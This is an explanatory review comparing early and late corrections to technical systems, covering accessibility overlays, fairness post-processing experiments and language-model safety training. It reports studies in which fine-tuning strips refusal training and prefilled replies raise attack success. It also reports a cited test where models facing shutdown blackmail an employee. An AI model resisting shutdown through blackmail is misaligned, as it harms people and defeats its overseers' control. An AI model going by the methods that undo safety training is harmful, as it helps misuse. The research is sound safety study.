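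The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, lists faults that people found when they manually tested sites using the overlay. One site's screen-reader text described a steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". On others, keyboard users could not leave the search box. The overlay also did not run on the outside pages where some sites sent customers to pay or book. The complaint says accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly every site they checked. These are allegations that the company settled, but independent tests of overlays have found similar problems.

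Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025), in *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, built two websites with known faults and added three overlays. Automated checks reported an improvement, but tests with a keyboard and a screen reader showed that major faults remained. Their fuller study, *Future Imperfect?* (2026), found that the overlays could correct some moderate faults, such as missing image descriptions and form labels, but that many severe ones remained, even on pages that an overlay reported as "100% compliant".

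Some overlays also created new barriers. *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024), from CREATE, an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington, summarises a survey and interviews with blind and low-vision users. Of 34 people who rated an overlay's effectiveness, 16 chose "not at all effective" and only 3 "very effective". Forty-two per cent of respondents had stopped using sites with overlays, most often because the site had become less accessible. An overlay's built-in screen-reader mode could clash with the screen reader a person already used. Some people benefited from simple adjustments to text size or contrast. The survey was small, but it found problems that a count of WCAG faults would miss.

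Several participants thought companies bought accessibility overlays to meet compliance goals. A site's owner pays the subscription and sees a reassuring report, while disabled visitors deal with the overlay's errors. The same could happen with a fairness patch if the firm that buys it also chooses the test. An automated score would then be poor evidence that the patch works, and the firm would need to test it with the people the fault affects.

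Overlays are a shallow repair as well as a late one, so their failures don't show that finished sites can't be repaired. Developers can also correct the page's own code. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) had the language model Kimi K2.5 correct the code of pages with known violations. Average violations per file fell from 3.98 to 1.7, but the model fully repaired fewer than 26 per cent of cases, and about 30 per cent of its patches altered the page's structure. Letting the model revise its repairs repeatedly raised computing costs by 52 per cent without improving the results. Stronger models are now available and may do better. The researchers counted violations with an automated checker, the kind of measure that had also made the overlays look better than they were. They did not compare the cost of these repairs with that of building the same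 pages accessibly from the start.

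## Experiments on classifiers: correcting data, training or outputs

Correcting a classifier's outputs is a shallow repair, like an accessibility overlay, but it has done much better in tests than overlays have. The tests are also more rigorous, because researchers can train thousands of classifiers on the same records, correct them at different stages and measure the results in the same way. These experiments vary which stage is corrected, not when the correction is made, but they still matter for retrofits, which often can change only the outputs.

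### One method of each kind

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that changes how much each training record counts. Suppose a firm's recruiters hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, or 40 per cent overall. To remove the link between sex and hiring, the developer gives each hired man a weight of 0.8 and each hired woman a weight of 1.33, so that each group counts as if it had 40 hires. Rejected men get a weight of 1.2 and rejected women 0.86. The developer can then train any kind of model on the weighted records.

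Exponentiated gradient reduction, an in-processing method, treats training as a game between two players. One looks for a model with few errors and low fairness penalties, while the other raises the penalty for whichever fairness requirement the model is breaking. The method is slow because it takes many rounds of training.

The best-known post-processing method, from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), sets a separate cut-off score for each group. The developer needs the scores, group membership and true outcomes of a sample of people to find the cut-offs, but only a person's score and group to apply them.

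### A worked example

Suppose the CV tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and shortlists everyone with at least 60. The firm checks it on 200 men and 200 women, half of each group qualified. These invented figures show what different cut-offs would do:

| Group | Cut-off | Qualified people shortlisted | Unqualified people shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70 | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Men | 60 | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
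| Women | 60 | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Women | 50 | 75 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

With a cut-off of 60 for everyone, the tool makes the right decision about 320 of the 400 people, or 80 per cent. But it favours men, whether or not they are qualified.

Equalized odds requires both rates to match, and no pair of cut-offs in the table achieves that. The firm can meet the requirement by making some decisions at random. It lowers the women's cut-off to 50, shortlists every man who scores at least 70, and tosses a coin for each man who scores between 60 and 70. Half of these men get through, about 15 qualified and 10 unqualified. The tool now shortlists 75 per cent of qualified people and 20 per cent of unqualified people in both groups. It classifies 310 people correctly, or 77.5 per cent, so the correction lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

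Fifteen qualified men lose their places, and only five qualified women gain one. People with the same score can also get different results. A woman with 55 makes the shortlist but a man with 55 does not, and a coin toss may decide between two men with 65.

A firm may accept a small remaining gap in return for better accuracy. The relaxed version of equalized odds sets a limit, *r*, on the gap:

P(shortlisted | group *a*, outcome *y*) − P(shortlisted | group *b*, outcome *y*) ≤ *r*

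This must hold for every pair of groups, in both directions, and for both outcomes, qualified and unqualified. The largest gap is 0.2 for the original tool and 0 for the corrected one. If the firm allows *r* = 0.1, it can keep the women's cut-off at 60 and use only the coin toss for men. The gaps are then 5 points for qualified people and 10 for unqualified people. Accuracy is 78.75 per cent, so the relaxation halves the loss of accuracy.

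### Eleven thousand models

Researchers have published hundreds of papers that aim to improve on this method, mostly by correcting the data or the training instead. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing, which corrects the outputs. (Hardt also co-developed the original method.) Researchers usually made post-processing satisfy equalized odds exactly, which lowers accuracy, while the other methods satisfied it only approximately. The methods also used different underlying models, so one could score higher simply because its model predicted better.

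To separate these effects, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", in which they take a model that went through a fairness method and choose new cut-offs for each group purely to maximise accuracy. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are. If a fairness-trained model reaches 81 per cent accuracy after unprocessing and an ordinary model reaches 82 per cent, the ordinary model has slightly better scores, even if its original decisions were much less fair. The researchers can then apply the same output correction to both.

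Their main tests used five sets of US census records, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each and four racial groups. The tasks included predicting people's income, employment and health insurance coverage. They tested 20 combinations, using four standard kinds of model alone and with five pre-processing or in-processing methods. They trained 50 versions of each combination with different settings, for a total of 1,000 models per dataset. They also repeated the tests with only two racial groups and added a medical survey of about 49,000 people, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

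For each dataset, the researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted that model's cut-offs for a range of values of *r*, in steps of 0.01, and tested the results on fresh records. In all 11 scenarios, this model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of statistical error, which was wide for the medical survey. Calculating the cut-offs usually took a few seconds once the scores were available, whereas exponentiated gradient reduction took about ten times as long as training the basic model.

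However, in three of the five main census tests, the most accurate model had used a fairness method before or during training. Two had used a pre-processing method that removes correlations with group membership, and one had used an in-processing method that tries out many fairness penalties. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores. This may be because they used more computing power. The experiment supports choosing cut-offs last, but it doesn't show that fairness work during training is useless.

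### Why changing the outputs can be enough

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that this approach is optimal under ideal conditions. A perfect score would give the true probability that an applicant is qualified, given their CV and group. Once the firm knew this score, the CV would add no information about whether the applicant is qualified.

Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however it was trained, can be replaced by a rule that uses only an applicant's group and perfect score. For each applicant, the rule uses the classifier's decision about a random person from the same group with the same perfect score. Individual decisions will change, but the expected rates for qualified and unqualified people in each group will not, so the rule is just as fair and accurate as the original classifier. Some rule of this kind is therefore as good as the best fair classifier anyone could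 train.

Real scores are imperfect, so Hardt and colleagues also limited how much this can matter. If accuracy is what counts, a corrected model's error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most

2√2 · *d*.

At each cut-off, the share of people above it on the real score may differ from the share above it on the perfect score. *d* is the largest such difference at any cut-off, measured separately for qualified and unqualified people in each group. If *d* is 0.01, the corrected model's error rate is at most about 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best possible fair model.

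Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed how output correction can fail badly. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified. A work sample correctly indicates whether an applicant is qualified 90 per cent of the time, and group membership does so 95 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. A classifier trained only to give accurate yes-or-no answers will rely on group membership alone. The output correction uses only the classifier's answer and the applicant's group, which in this case carry the same information. It can equalise the error rates only by ignoring both, so it is wrong half the time. A classifier trained under equalized odds would have used the work sample and been wrong 10 per cent of the time.

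This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a yes-or-no answer discards the probability behind it. A good score would have shown that applicants with a strong work sample are more likely to be qualified than others in their group. But scores can also leave out such information. In another of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, a limit on the model's complexity makes it rely on group membership alone, and the corrected scores again do no better than chance. They recommend combining the approaches by applying an approximate fairness constraint during training and then correcting the outputs using fresh data.

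Cruz and Hardt found no such failure in their data. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, produced all the winning models in the census tests, and they suggest that it probably comes close to the perfect score on data of this kind. A firm that buys a tool that gives only yes-or-no answers shouldn't expect the same results.

*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) proves that pre-processing beats post-processing under fairly mild conditions. Pre-processing here means altering the features that go into a finished classifier, rather than correcting the training data. Its advantage is that it can use all of a person's features, while the post-processing it is compared with can use only the classifier's output and the person's group. A firm could add either one after launch, so the result does not show that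 early correction is better.

### Why another comparison favoured early correction

*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 versions of 13 fairness methods and reached the opposite conclusion to Cruz and Hardt. Post-processing was on average 2 to 5 per cent less accurate than corrections to data or training that aimed at the same kind of fairness. Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement.

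| | Islam and colleagues | Cruz and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Logistic regression, a simple model | The most accurate of 1,000 models |
| What the equalized odds correction changes | Yes-or-no answers | Cut-offs on scores |
| Size of the datasets | As few as 1,000 records | 49,000 to 2.3 million records |

All three differences put output corrections at a disadvantage in the study by Islam and colleagues. A simple model is likely to be further from the perfect score, a yes-or-no answer carries less information, and small samples make it harder to choose good cut-offs. Together, these differences probably explain much of the disagreement, although neither study tested them separately.

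The choice of data may also matter. Islam and colleagues used two popular datasets that Cruz and Hardt deliberately avoided. One contains records of criminal defendants and has known measurement problems. The other covers 1,000 German credit applicants from the 1970s and doesn't reliably record their sex.

Islam and colleagues did find that correcting outputs was usually faster and held up better when the training data contained errors. But it more often gave different results to two people who differed only in the sensitive attribute, as in the example of the man and the woman who both scored 55.

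### When output corrections help

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested the three kinds of correction on models trained with private synthetic data. These are artificial records that a hospital, for example, might release instead of its patients' files. They imitate the real records, with enough added noise that no single person's record influences them much. The study covered four datasets, three kinds of model and 12 levels of privacy, and scored each result by combining prediction quality with the gap between groups. Post-processing did better than pre-processing in 72.8 per cent of the paired comparisons and better than in-processing in 79.2 per cent.

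These figures compare the best-scoring method of each kind in each case, which a developer could not identify in advance. They also leave out one of the three post-processing methods, which was erratic. The average advantage was small, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 0 is ideal. Angelozzi and Arcolezi think post-processing did well because it works on the model's predictions, whereas the other methods have to learn a correction from noisy data. In the main tests, post-processing also used real records to choose its adjustments, but it kept its lead when the researchers replaced these with private ones.

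The results also depended on the fairness measure. Across all the methods, corrections usually narrowed the gaps between groups in true positive rates and selection rates, but they narrowed the gap in overall accuracy in only 40 per cent of cases.

An output correction can also make a system less fair. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one widely used method in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm loans, to try to equalise the share of each group that the model selected. The correction improved 9 of the 14 cases that began with a gap above 0.2, but worsened 3 of the 4 that began below 0.05. For example, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.351 to 0.030 in one model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, while the gap between types of business rose from 0.009 to 0.031 in one that predicted which farm loans would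 default.

Most of the failures in the high-gap cases came from how Narla measured the gap or set the cut-offs. The criminal justice test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and changing one or two decisions about such a small group can produce a huge gap. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the correction improved 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, Narla had chosen the cut-offs using the same records that had trained the model, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. Choosing them on separate records cut it to 0.007 instead. The study shows when a late correction works, but it didn't test earlier ones, so it can't show whether they would have worked better.

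It also shows that a good fairness figure can hide a bad outcome. One model predicted loan defaults 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. After the correction the ratio was almost 1. But a lender that checked only the ratio would have missed that the model now predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income group, when only 20 per cent of all borrowers defaulted. Narla changed the accuracy goal at the same time, which caused part of the rise in predicted defaults.

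### Text models and hidden bias

Developers of text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model and fine-tune it for their own task. Removing a bias from the pretrained model once would benefit every developer who later uses it, provided the correction survives fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does.

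One of the biases they studied makes hate speech detectors flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they name a group. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa on one collection of posts, penalising it for relying on the names of groups, and then fine-tuned it again on other posts without any correction. The posts came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table shows how much false alarm rates differed between groups on test sentences, with lower figures being fairer.

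| Final training data | No earlier fine-tuning | Earlier fine-tuning without correction | Earlier fine-tuning with correction | Correction in the final fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, after other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab, after Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront, after Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The early correction partly carried over, most clearly when both rounds used posts from the same source. When the source changed, much of the improvement came from the extra fine-tuning rather than the correction. Correcting the final model directly worked best on this measure in all three cases, but it could make the detector less accurate, while the early correction roughly preserved or improved accuracy.

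Results differed on other tasks. For a detector that wrongly flagged African American English, only the early correction worked, not the direct one. For a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, the early correction left more gender bias than ordinary fine-tuning alone. Jin and colleagues conclude that correcting the shared model doesn't work as well as correcting the final one, but takes fewer resources and is easier for other developers to use.

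Later researchers have been more doubtful. Steed and colleagues tested whether bias passes from pretrained models into the systems built on them in a 2022 paper titled *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. A 2024 paper that cites it makes a stronger claim in its title, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*.

A correction can also look successful because the test measures too little. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Both methods greatly reduced the bias as their makers had defined it, but they were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". Gonen and Goldberg could still recover it from the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to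 "he" but still sit among other jobs that people associate with women. A program that uses the embeddings could pick up that pattern, so developers who correct a shared component still have to test the finished system.

### What an output correction requires

To use separate cut-offs, a firm must know each applicant's group when it decides. Many firms don't collect this information, and applicants may not want to give it. Using it may also be unlawful. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex. Khodadadian and colleagues regard giving a classifier this information as disparate treatment, or direct discrimination, but assume that a separate correction may use it. A court might not accept that distinction if the correction decides who makes the shortlist. Some earlier corrections avoid the problem by using group membership only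 in training, so the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. This can be a good reason to correct a system early, even if a late correction would be more accurate.

The firm also needs to know which applicants were qualified. Cruz and Hardt's census records contain the true outcome for everyone, but an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done. After launch, the firm might have to shortlist some low-scoring applicants to collect the missing data. Whoever operates the system can also undo a new cut-off as quickly as the developer set it, which has been a problem in police use.

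The strongest evidence for output corrections comes from tables of facts about people, such as age, education and occupation. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where a model may be much further from the perfect score and their result might not hold.

All these methods also treat the recorded outcome as correct, so none of them addresses a badly chosen target, such as past recruiters' biased decisions. Real systems have had this fault, and fixing it required changing the target.

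Error rates can't show where a disparity comes from. Hardt and colleagues describe two lending models. One lowers people's scores because of their group. The other uses only their wealth, which affects whether they repay but differs between groups. The researchers chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes follow exactly the same pattern in both cases. Anyone who sees only these three things can't tell the models apart and will apply the same correction to both.

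## Experiments on language models: refusing harmful requests

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge amount of web text, good and bad, and then teach it to refuse harmful requests in post-training. Critics want developers to shape the pretraining text too, because they expect safety learned early to last longer.

Researchers mostly test refusal by measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests, which is called its attack success rate. Customers often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, so the rate after further training on harmless material matters as much as the rate at release. Research teams use different test requests and judges, so most of these rates are comparable only within a study. The models in these experiments have at most about 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the leading commercial models.

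### Why added safety can be shallow

A language model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability of a particular harmful reply is therefore

P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

Post-training can bring the chance of a harmful reply close to zero only by making the model almost never start one. If such a reply were already started, the model would finish it as readily as before. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found signs of this in Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. They went through harmful answers token by token, comparing each model's predictions with those of its version without safety training. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

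Llama-2 began its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The version without safety training answered 68.6 per cent of the requests harmfully, but this fell to 2.1 per cent when researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training material. People who write example replies to harmful requests refuse at once, so the examples include no replies that start to help and then stop. When training instead rewards the model's own replies, the model soon opens nearly all of them with a refusal, so it gets little practice at stopping after it has started to help.

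Fine-tuning changes these opening tokens the most. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.5 per cent for Llama-2 and 1.8 per cent for Gemma. "Constrained" fine-tuning limits how much the model's predictions for the first five tokens can change.

| Task | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
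|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore seriously damaged one model and hardly damaged the other. The constraint prevented most of the damage and hardly interfered with learning the new skill, although Llama-2 learned somewhat less mathematics. But the constraint helps only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it, which a company can require when it sells fine-tuning as a service but not when anyone can download the model.

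Late training can also make safety extend beyond the first few words of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained the finished Llama-2 further on 256 examples of replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, along with ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities. Across eight adversarial tests, attack success rates fell from 36–84 per cent to 1–19 per cent, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers dropped only slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from post-training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. Shallowness is thus a fault of common post-training methods, and developers can correct much of it without returning to pretraining.

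Safety training, however, is still easy to undo in more recent models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 extra safety training until neither complied with any of the harmful test requests. Fine-tuning all of the models' weights on just 100 harmless examples then raised compliance to between 60 and 86 per cent. Models given 10,000 safety examples were only somewhat more resistant than those given 256.

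Safety examples repaired the damage just as quickly. Ten brought attack success back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models still produced an internal signal for refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. Copying the final layer's activity from a safe model into a damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. Late safety training of this kind is easily lost, but a small number of examples can restore it if someone tests the model after each round of fine-tuning.

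### Safety in the pretraining text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to make safety more durable by changing what a model reads from the beginning. They used automatic classifiers to rate web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, and then made four changes:

- **Rewriting:** They had another language model recast moderately harmful documents with more context. A caption to a photograph of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
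- **Refusals:** They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why.
- **Moral education:** They turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the subject.
- **Tagging:** They scattered a special marker through unsafe documents so that the model would associate it with harmful text.

The marker also allows another way of generating replies, called SafeBeam. The program keeps several candidate continuations, repeatedly discards the half that the model rates most likely to lead to the marker, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

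Straight after pretraining, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 11 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained on unchanged web text. Both then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples, and both ended up near zero. The difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics:

| Pretraining text | Attack success after fine-tuning |
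|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated safe | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tagging | About 8% |

Introducing the tags only in post-training left the rate at about 30 per cent. Maini and colleagues conclude that safety must be built in and cannot be added afterwards.

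Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Every model in the table had safety post-training, so the experiment compares late training alone with early and late training together. The early measures used about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, while post-training used a much smaller collection of dialogues, so some of the benefit may come from the amount of safety material rather than its timing. Adding a few safety examples afterward, as Guo and colleagues did successfully, might also have closed much of the gap, but the researchers did not try it.

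Standard tests of ability showed no loss from the safety measures, but some of these tests could hardly have detected one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all the models scored between 27 and 29 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, compared early and late training more closely. To teach models to check their own writing, they inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of text. One model saw these verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, and another only in post-training. Both stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, the model trained on verdicts only in post-training soon stopped checking its writing, while the other mostly continued. Including the verdicts in pretraining therefore added protection against deliberate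 misuse but was unnecessary for ordinary fine-tuning.

That protection depended on the developer's control of the fine-tuning process. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own examples into each fine-tuning dataset and prompted the model to begin with a safety check. Without these two measures, the success rate of attacks on the model with early training was about 21 per cent instead of 0 after harmless fine-tuning, and about 80 per cent instead of 7 after harmful fine-tuning. They also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues had released. After harmful fine-tuning, more than 75 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, and more than 60 per cent succeeded even with SafeBeam.

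Early and late training can thus work together, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found for values and motives.

### When to start during pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers then asked whether safety measures have to begin at the start of pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, introducing the measures at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens or after 60 per cent. They trained another model only on documents rated safe, without the other measures, and also tested versions with rewriting and refusals but no tags.

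They tested the models straight after pretraining, after identical post-training, and again after fine-tuning on school mathematics. They generated replies in two ways: ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most probable, and SafeBeam. The best starting point depended on the method:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
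| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Harder adversarial test | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language before training on the safety material, whereas SafeBeam requires the model to associate the tag strongly with harmful text, which takes longer. In support, they found that models with an early start separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly in their internal activity, especially when the training included tags. They did not test the explanation directly.

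An early start had other small advantages. Scores on tests of ability averaged 37.2 per cent for a start at 0 per cent and 35.6 per cent for a start at 60 per cent. With ordinary sampling, models that started early were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of them, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

These results count against the idea that an earlier start is always safer. They do not show that a developer can repair an ordinary model late, because the delayed models never trained on unfiltered web text. A developer who patches an existing model has to deal with whatever it learned from such text. In the experiment, a model whose safety measures began 60 per cent of the way through training had trained on 360 billion tokens of text rated safe, and then trained on 240 billion that included rewritten harmful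 material and refusals. A fair test would pretrain models on unfiltered text and introduce the same quantity of safety material at different points.

The quantity of safety material varied here too, because models that started on it earlier saw more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. That is reasonable, but the effects of timing and quantity could still partly cancel out. The margins of error for the attack success rates come from generating replies repeatedly, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

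### What filtering can remove

With ordinary sampling, the model that saw only safe documents was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining. Maini and colleagues had similarly found that their filtered model did worse after fine-tuning than the one trained on unchanged web text. They argue that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining and then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. Models trained on toxic text were more toxic at first, but their toxicity was easier to reduce. Too much toxic text, however, could make a model harder to correct. Up to a point, these results conflict with Catapang's argument that faults in the data make later interventions less effective.

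Filtering has been much more successful at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some flagged documents to a classifier. The filtering needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

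The researchers tested the models with questions on biology related to such risks. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training could. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles left the filtered models unchanged, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic.

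This durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their makers cannot recall copies after discovering a fault, so a later fix may never reach the people using them.

A model trained on filtered data could still use the missing facts if a document supplied them. Circuit breaking, applied late in training, made this harder. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, although the combination did not withstand every test. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms.

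O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from tendencies to explain why filtering worked for them and not for Maini and colleagues. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents keeps a model from learning the facts. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on rare facts, and a model can pick them up from many kinds of text. O'Brien's team retested models from the *Safety Pretraining* study and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. This result fits the explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by varying knowledge and tendencies within one experiment.

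A model can also infer knowledge that was removed from its training data. Li and colleagues invented a set of links between compounds and health outcomes, and trained small models on descriptions of them. They removed all the text that explained how to cause a harmful outcome, but kept warnings about which compounds had harmful effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still complied with 43 per cent of harmful requests, because it could work backwards from the warnings. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes cut compliance to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. Adding the safety verdicts instead cut compliance to about 2 per cent and kept accuracy at 75 per cent. Developers who filter out dangerous facts therefore also have to consider what a model could infer from the rest.

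### Transferring pretrained safety into finished models

Pretraining is expensive, and most organisations that use a language model could not repeat it to make the model safer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a finished model could acquire the durable safety of one that had learned it in pretraining. The "teacher" was SafeLM, and the main "student" was SmolLM2, a model of the same size and design that had gone through ordinary pretraining.

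The student generated its own replies to prompts drawn from SafeLM's safety material. At each token, the researchers adjusted the student to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's, so the training corrected mistakes that the student actually made. At the same time, they trained the student on ordinary instructions so that it would keep its other abilities. They then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics. "Ability" in the table is the average score on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics before that fine-tuning.

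| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Rise in points | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
| Student corrected by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| Student corrected by a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |
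| Student trained on replies written by SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |

The transfer more than halved the damage from fine-tuning without reducing the student's ability. The last two rows show that the transfer needed both a teacher with pretrained safety and corrections to the student's own replies. The student had already finished pretraining, so this was a late repair. But it relied on early work that Maini and colleagues had done on another model, so early work on one model might be reused for many later repairs.

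The gap in ability scores between SafeLM and SmolLM2 probably comes mostly from differences in their training other than safety pretraining. In earlier results from Maini and colleagues, a model trained on unchanged web text averaged about 27.7 per cent on the same four tests, before any post-training. This casts doubt on Shang and colleagues' suggestion that safety pretraining lowered SafeLM's score.

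The transfer also worked for larger models from a different family, though less well. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 11.57 per cent of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 18.74 per cent after ordinary safety training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.86 and 16.66 per cent.

Shang and colleagues also used one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* to correct a finished model that had the unwanted biological knowledge. The corrected model scored 31.3 per cent on questions about that knowledge, and 32.0 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics. A standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model produced a lower score at first, 28.1 per cent, but the score rose to 36.3 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

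SafeLM was the only teacher in the study that had learned to refuse during pretraining, and its students' refusals were less durable than its own. In a separate test, the researchers replaced some of the mathematics examples with harmful ones. With 10 per cent harmful examples, attacks succeeded 51.0 per cent of the time against the student corrected by SafeLM and 57.4 per cent of the time against the one with ordinary safety training. With 20 per cent, the two students had similarly high attack success rates, while SafeLM's own rate was 23.2 per cent.

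## Experiments on language models: values and motives

A model can refuse every harmful request and still do harm that nobody requested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the employee. Refusal training prepares a model badly for this situation because there is no harmful request to refuse. The outcome depends on the model's values, meaning what it favours when considerations conflict. Developers have usually taught values in post-training, but several teams have tested whether starting earlier works better.

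### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text includes many stories in which AI turns against people. A model trained to predict such text may associate the role of "AI assistant" with bad behaviour, and behave badly when given that role. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training. They trained one on ordinary web text, one on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in one model's artificial documents and badly in the other's.

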